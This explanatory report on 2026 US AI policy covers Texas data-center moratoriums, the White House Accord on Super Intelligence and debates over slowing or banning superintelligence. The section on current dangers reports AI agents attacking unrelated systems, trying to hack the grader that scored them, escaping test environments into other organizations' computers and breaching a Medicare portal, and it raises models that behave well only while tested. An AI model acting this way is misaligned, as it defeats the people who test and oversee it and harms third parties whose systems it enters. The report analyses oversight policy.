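| Building outside city limits | Mostly the landowner; counties have little power | Nothing directly |

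The governor has less control over the two commissions than Abbott's letters suggest. Abbott appointed the current members, who serve staggered six-year terms. A Texas governor can remove only her own appointees, and only if two-thirds of the state Senate agrees. The Senate, which still has a Republican majority, must also confirm new members. If the commissioners decide to resume approvals, Hinojosa may be unable to stop them.

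Thomas Gleeson, the utility commission's chair, told Abbott in July that the commission would need new legislation to regulate the industry more fully. Critics of Abbott's August directive also wanted him to call lawmakers back to pass state laws, according to *Texas governor's data center moratorium prompts calls for special legislative session* (Weber, 2026).

If the commissioners do cooperate, Hinojosa has some leverage, because her moratorium would last until the legislature acts (Foxhall, 2026, *Under Hinojosa, Texas data center approvals could stay paused*). Republican senators who want construction to resume would have a reason to pass at least some of her protections. But the longer the pause lasts, the stronger a developer's argument that the agencies are neglecting their legal duty to decide applications.

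Some of her plans could conflict with the Texas constitution. She wants water contracts with data centers to become unenforceable if they threaten a community's supply. Texas generally forbids retroactive laws and laws that impair contracts, although courts have allowed some that protect public safety and welfare, according to E&E News' *Push to regulate Texas data centers crimped by calendar*. Applying the rule only to new contracts would avoid most of this conflict.

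Texas counties can't simply impose their own moratoriums. Hood County rejected two proposals in February after a Republican state senator warned that it lacked the authority. Hill County adopted one in May but repealed it a month later after a developer sued for $100 million, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). Cities have more power, and in June San Marcos became the first in Texas to impose a moratorium. The legislature could give counties similar powers or take them away from cities.

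Washington would have few good ways to respond to a Texas moratorium. ERCOT's grid is largely separate from the rest of the country's, so FERC has much less authority there than in other states and can't approve power lines that the state has rejected. The federal government owns less than 2% of the land in Texas. It could lease out parts of military bases such as Fort Bliss, near El Paso, which is outside ERCOT's grid, but the project would still need a power supply, as well as water in a desert.

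The EPA's stronger option is to take over air permitting. Texas issues most federal air permits in the state on the EPA's behalf, but the EPA can issue them itself if Texas stops meeting its obligations under the Clean Air Act. It did this in December 2010, when Texas refused to issue permits for greenhouse gases, and the state didn't take over that work until 2014. A long refusal to process data centers' applications might justify a similar step, but it would take time, and a federal air permit would not connect a data center to ERCOT's grid.

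### A national rule or state choice?

The case for a national rule is strongest for AI models. A developer usually sells the same model in every state, so one large state's rules can influence the model sold in all of them. Complying with many different laws is also harder for a start-up than for Google. The best reply is that Congress has not passed its own standard. If it suspends state laws first, people could lose protection against discrimination or fake nude images, with no federal protection to replace it.

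The argument for overriding refusals of data centers is that the neighbors bear most of the drawbacks, so each town has a reason to refuse and hope that another will accept, even if the country would benefit from more data centers. Congress let FERC approve gas pipelines partly because a single state could otherwise block a project that served many others.

But a pipeline has to cross the states between the gas field and its customers, while a data center can often go somewhere else. In Reason's *Federalism will save the data centers* (2026), Christian Britschgi argued that the industry should expect more help from federalism than from preemption. He wrote that state legislatures have overridden local opposition to new housing but are unlikely to do the same for something as unpopular as data centers. Trump argued similarly in August when he warned reluctant communities that other places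 would gladly take the projects. If he is right, the federal government doesn't need to force any state or community to accept them.

This argument gets weaker as more states refuse. By July, six states, including Virginia, were considering moratorium bills, and Axios' *New York offers Democrats a roadmap for data center fight* (2026) suggested that other governors might copy Hochul's use of executive power. Competition between states also doesn't help a family whose electricity bill rises because of a data center across the state line. That would be a good reason for federal rules on who pays for power, but not for forcing a county to accept a data center.

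States can also override local decisions. Maine's legislature passed a statewide moratorium on data centers in 2026, but Governor Janet Mills, a Democrat, vetoed it because it would have blocked one in a town that had struggled since its mill closed, according to Fortune (2026).

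## How does the declaration bear on calls to slow or ban superintelligence?

Trump was using "Super Intelligence" as a name for AI in general, so his declaration was not really a reply to people who want to slow or ban superintelligence. But he had already taken a side in that dispute in September 2026, when he rejected AI company leaders' calls for a slower pace. He opposes binding limits, but not every kind of caution. Two weeks after rejecting those calls, he had six companies sign a voluntary safety agreement. He has also asked companies to show the government their most powerful models before release, and has talked with China about "joint guardrails".

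### Nine hours in September

On Saturday, September 12, Anthropic's head, Amodei, asked the AI industry to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. First, AI systems had begun to do much of the work of building their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, and progress had sped up drastically since about the summer. Second, Amodei was worried by an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the "grader" that evaluated their work.

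Amodei did not want to halt AI training. He wanted companies to take enough time to make their models safe, and outsiders to confirm that they had. He proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company gives independent evaluators the kind of access an employee has, so they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. They would need government support for some of this, since antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors.
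3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, including a way to verify it.

Dario Amodei's rivals responded within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right", and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed on the need "to pace the frontier". Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, thought the details needed work but the direction was correct. OpenAI also called for mandatory national safety requirements based on what a model can do.

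Trump answered on Monday, attacking Amodei by name and writing that the only "guardrails" AI needs are "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He argued that China would gain most from a slowdown and that his administration already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies". Roytburg reported that Vice President JD Vance called the companies' proposals a "Trojan horse" for regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules in their own favor, for example by supporting requirements that smaller competitors can't afford to meet.

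Vance's suspicion is reasonable. Gil Luria, a technology analyst, told Fortune that only large AI companies can pay for big safety teams, lawyers and compliance staff, so rules written with their help could protect them from competition. But lawmakers can reduce this problem by exempting small companies. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier models, places its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

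Some critics on the left distrust the companies just as much but want stricter rules. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous. But he pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public, and he questioned whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself.

Investors took the talk of a slowdown seriously. Nvidia and other chipmakers fell more than 3% that Monday, while Meta and Alphabet rose. The chipmakers also did worst after the election in November, when investors again feared that companies would build fewer data centers.

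### The Accord

On September 29, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six company leaders: Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon, which also develop AI models, did not sign.

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, described four layers of checks for companies that train and release frontier models:

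- The company monitors what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, both during training and after release. It looks for dangers such as help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons, and makes sure its models don't hack into systems.
- A separate internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
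- An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them and oversees the repairs.

This resembles how a bank manages financial risk. If the engineers responsible for a model miss a problem or hide it, three other groups have a chance to find it. The auditor is less independent than a government inspector, though, because the company normally chooses and pays the auditor.

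The companies also promised to meet regularly to develop common standards. The Accord says turning these measures into law may "eventually" make sense, but it creates no new legal requirements. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump told reporters the Accord was "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing".

In practice, "morally binding" means that a company that breaks its promise risks embarrassment and perhaps Trump's anger, but no fine under the Accord. Other laws might still apply. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, so it could pursue a company that publicly claimed to have passed an audit that never took place. A company that did a poor audit would face much less risk.

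Amodei signed the Accord but called it only "a start". David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to Trump's leadership. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that Vance used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

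### One document or two?

The Accord is separate from the renaming order, although Trump signed both on the same day. Stanciuc described the pages with the company leaders' signatures as part of the order, but she linked to the Truth Social post that Mascellino and Basu both identify as the Accord.

The other evidence supports the same conclusion. Compton called the Accord "separate", and the American Presidency Project, an online archive of presidential papers, lists it under its own title. An executive order needs only the president's signature, so Musk's or Zuckerberg's would add nothing.

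### What each side wants

Trump and his allies have a serious argument for moving fast. If advanced AI brings great military and economic power, the United States is safer having it before China does. An American slowdown would also do little to prevent a disaster if another country built the same dangerous system a few months later. Delay could also make sick people wait longer for cures. Amodei himself thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

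Trump also argues that existing law is enough. In his September 21 post, reported by Raw Story, he wrote that the Justice Department and other agencies would "rein things in if we have to". But prosecutors usually act after the damage is done, and the main federal law against hacking generally requires that someone knowingly or intentionally broke into a computer. That would be hard to prove against a company whose AI agent did so unprompted.

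Supporters of binding tests accept that AI will keep advancing but don't trust competing companies to hold themselves back. A company that delays a model for safety reasons may lose customers to one that doesn't, but a legal requirement applies to both. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published after the election, proposed a law with five main elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and a controlled pace for the most advanced AI. The Senate draft from September that would let the government block unsafe models is a step toward such a law.

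People who want a halt think tests may not be enough. Nobody has shown how to control a machine much more capable than its makers, and a machine that detected a test might behave well only until the test ended. A mistake could be impossible to correct. Supporters of a halt see no reason to take that risk while ordinary AI can still bring many of the benefits.

The best-known call for a ban is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published in October 2025. It calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be built safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". The signers include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak. The conditions are demanding, but the prohibition could be lifted if they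 were met, and it would not apply to present-day uses of AI.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar turned a similar idea into a bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would outlaw superintelligence and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. The precursor clause is meant to stop companies before they reach superintelligence, because a ban might come too late once they have. It is also the bill's most vulnerable part, because existing systems may have some of the traits. *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, makes this objection in its title. In November, Casar said his priority for the next Congress would be a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement.

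Some of Trump's supporters also want to slow AI down. Steve Bannon, his former chief strategist, signed the 2025 Statement and opposed that year's attempt to stop states from enforcing their AI laws. Bannon has warned that AI will destroy office jobs for people under 30, and he regards technology executives as an elite that is remaking society without asking anyone. These objections apply even if AI stays under human control, because obedient AI could still put people out of work and give a few companies enormous power. Bannon's support for limits makes it harder for Trump to dismiss them as a left-wing cause.

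### Would a slowdown hand China the lead?

A simple calculation shows why this objection is hard to dismiss. Suppose American companies are eight months ahead of Chinese ones and agree to work at half speed, while the Chinese companies continue as before. The gap shrinks by half a month every month and disappears after 16 months. In that time the Americans make eight months of progress, which leaves them eight extra months for safety work. Stopping completely would gain them the same eight months, because the gap would then disappear after eight months.

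American companies can't delay superintelligence by more than their lead over China without falling behind. Amodei accepts this limit, according to Berkowitz. But Amodei also wrote that he hoped for "an extra year or two", and the best Chinese models are only some months behind. To get that much time, he would need either a longer lead or China's cooperation.

The calculation assumes that Chinese companies would keep up their pace without American help, but they learn a good deal from American models and published research, so they might slow down too. The US government could also lengthen the lead by restricting sales of advanced chips, as Amodei recommends. Trump has not been consistent about such restrictions. In December 2025, he agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200, a powerful chip though not its newest, to approved customers in China.

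Evidence about China's intentions is mixed. Berkowitz saw no sign in September that anyone there was having a similar change of heart. The two governments did agree that month to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, and Amodei applauded the White House for it. A hotline could help keep either government from mistaking a runaway agent for a deliberate attack, but it wouldn't slow development in either country.

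A real limit on superintelligence would be much harder to arrange. The two countries would have to agree on what to restrict and how to check compliance, probably by tracking large collections of AI chips. Neither could easily inspect all the software running on the other's computers. This difficulty is a good reason to doubt a treaty will come soon, but it doesn't show that an uncontrolled race would be safer.

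### Do voluntary promises hold?

Anthropic has kept at least one of its September promises. Amodei wrote in November that embedded evaluators had begun working with the company. Their presence is better evidence than a signature because it lets outsiders contradict the company's own account.

Anthropic also dropped its unilateral commitments to pause development in February 2026. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, cited this decision in November when it organized a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Critics think voluntary commitments are unreliable because a company may have good reasons to change a policy when its competitors don't follow it.

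OpenAI's record is also concerning. According to a New York Times report summarized by Basu, the company's leaders dismissed internal safety concerns, and months later its models started breaking into other organizations' computers. The report appeared the same day OpenAI's president signed the Accord. The Accord's outside auditor and board committee are supposed to catch this kind of failure, because a warning that an executive ignores could still reach them, but the board must be willing to act on it.

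In September, Sacks used the companies' words against them by daring OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". Companies can reasonably reply that slowing down alone would only hand business to less careful competitors. But the same reply undermines the Accord, which relies on each company to restrain itself. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) noted that putting their agreement into practice would be harder than reaching it.

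Another gap in the Accord is that none of its four layers limits how fast a company may improve its models. A company could monitor, audit and report on a model perfectly and still be racing toward superintelligence.

### How dangerous are current systems?

The strongest evidence is the companies' own disclosures. Mascellino writes that Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organizations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI also disclosed incidents in which models got beyond their tests.

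In June, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal, and the government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister considered the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The delay is a good argument for mandatory reporting, since officials can't protect a system from breaches they don't know about.

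These incidents are real failures of control, but they caused little lasting harm. Amodei admits that nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face incident and that the economic damage was minimal. He worries that a more capable swarm with the same faults could do far worse. He thought that within six to twelve months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This forecast comes from someone whose company, Anthropic, sells AI and competes with OpenAI, but he also cited Anthropic's own failures, and a slowdown would limit Anthropic too.

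Some employees are more worried than their employers. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, estimated the risk of extinction within a decade at above 10%, though he considered current models low-risk. On November 24, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many staff at the two companies no longer thought their strongest internal models could be released safely.

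Insiders have seen models and test results that the public hasn't, so their warnings deserve attention. But people who resign in protest are not a representative sample of researchers, and Hubinger's 10% is a personal judgment, not a measured rate. Anthropic's warning to investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" is weaker evidence, because companies selling shares often list every risk they can think of, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits.

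Trump calls the warnings a "Hoax", and on September 21 he compared them to predictions that global warming would kill everyone within twelve years. The comparison doesn't address the incidents the companies have disclosed. A better reply would be that engineers can learn from small failures and fix them before AI becomes more dangerous. Amodei partly agrees. He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behavior, but that today's models are "an almost endless gold mine of insight". He and Trump's allies disagree mainly about whether researchers can learn fast enough without slowing development.

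### What Americans want

Polls show strong support for rules on AI, though the results depend on the choices people are given. In spring 2025, Gallup asked Americans whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, or develop AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules. They preferred keeping the rules by 80% to 9%. The question is useful because it includes a possible drawback of safety rules, but it leaves out the one Trump stresses most, which is falling behind China.

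In a Future of Life Institute survey of 2,000 adults in the fall of 2025, 64% said nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or ever. Only 5% favored fast development without regulation. The institute campaigns for a ban, and the 64% combines people who want a permanent ban with people who would accept superhuman AI after enough testing. The condition "proven safe" also sounds so sensible that few people would reject it.

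More recently, AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026) reported public doubts about the pace of development. Someone can think AI is moving too fast without wanting to ban superintelligence, so none of these polls shows majority support for the Sanders and Casar bill. But they do show that Trump's position on guardrails is unpopular, and a voter could oppose it without living near a data center.

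### Is Trump really "100% in favor"?

Trump's June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, is the best evidence that he sees some risk in advanced AI. He told officials to design a system in which developers can voluntarily give the government access to "covered frontier models" for 30 days before release, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. National security agencies develop tests of models' hacking abilities and decide which models count as covered. The National Security Agency runs classified benchmarks, according to Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026).

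If a new model is good at finding software flaws, the advance access could let officials warn hospitals or power companies to repair theirs before criminals can use the model. But the order does not let the government approve or block a release, as Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) pointed out. A developer could refuse to take part, or release its model even after officials had found something alarming.

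The White House was uneasy even about its own executive order on AI. Trump had withdrawn an earlier version because of concerns that it could make American companies less competitive. *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) describes the final order as a major change of direction. *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* (Daily, Halse and colleagues, 2026) calls it the most comprehensive step on AI governance of Trump's second term, but also notes that the White House denied conducting oversight of AI models. The administration later completed the voluntary framework, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*.

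The table compares the order with what Trump did and said afterwards.

| Date in 2026 | Trump's action or statement | Limit on AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| June 2 | Asked developers for access to covered frontier models before release | Voluntary |
| September 14 | Called a strong and smart president the only guardrail AI needs | None |
| September 22 | Rejected international control of AI at the United Nations | None |
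| September 29 | Signed the Accord with six companies | Voluntary |
| November 6 | Declared himself "100% in favor of Super Intelligence" | None |
| Later in November | Said he and Xi Jinping agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed | None so far |

Trump's record fits "100% in favor" if the phrase means that he wants AI to advance and won't impose legal limits on the companies developing it, but not if it means that he sees no need for precautions. His June order contradicts his claim that the president is the only guardrail AI needs, since it relies on technical experts to find dangers that a president could not find alone. A president who wanted to act as the guardrail would still need information about those dangers, which companies are free to withhold.

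At the UN, Trump vowed that the United States would lead in AI and rejected "globalist" control (Clark 2026, *Trump*, RedState). Two months later, he discussed guardrails with China's president in Shenzhen. These positions may be consistent, because Trump would negotiate the terms of a deal with China himself and could walk away, whereas an international regulator might make decisions that the United States opposed.

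The talks produced few details. In its account of them, China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", Thorbecke (2026) reported in *The AI arms race has a new front*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement released after the talks included that agreement, according to Voice of America. A written version of the agreement would limit how armies use AI, but companies could still build superintelligence.
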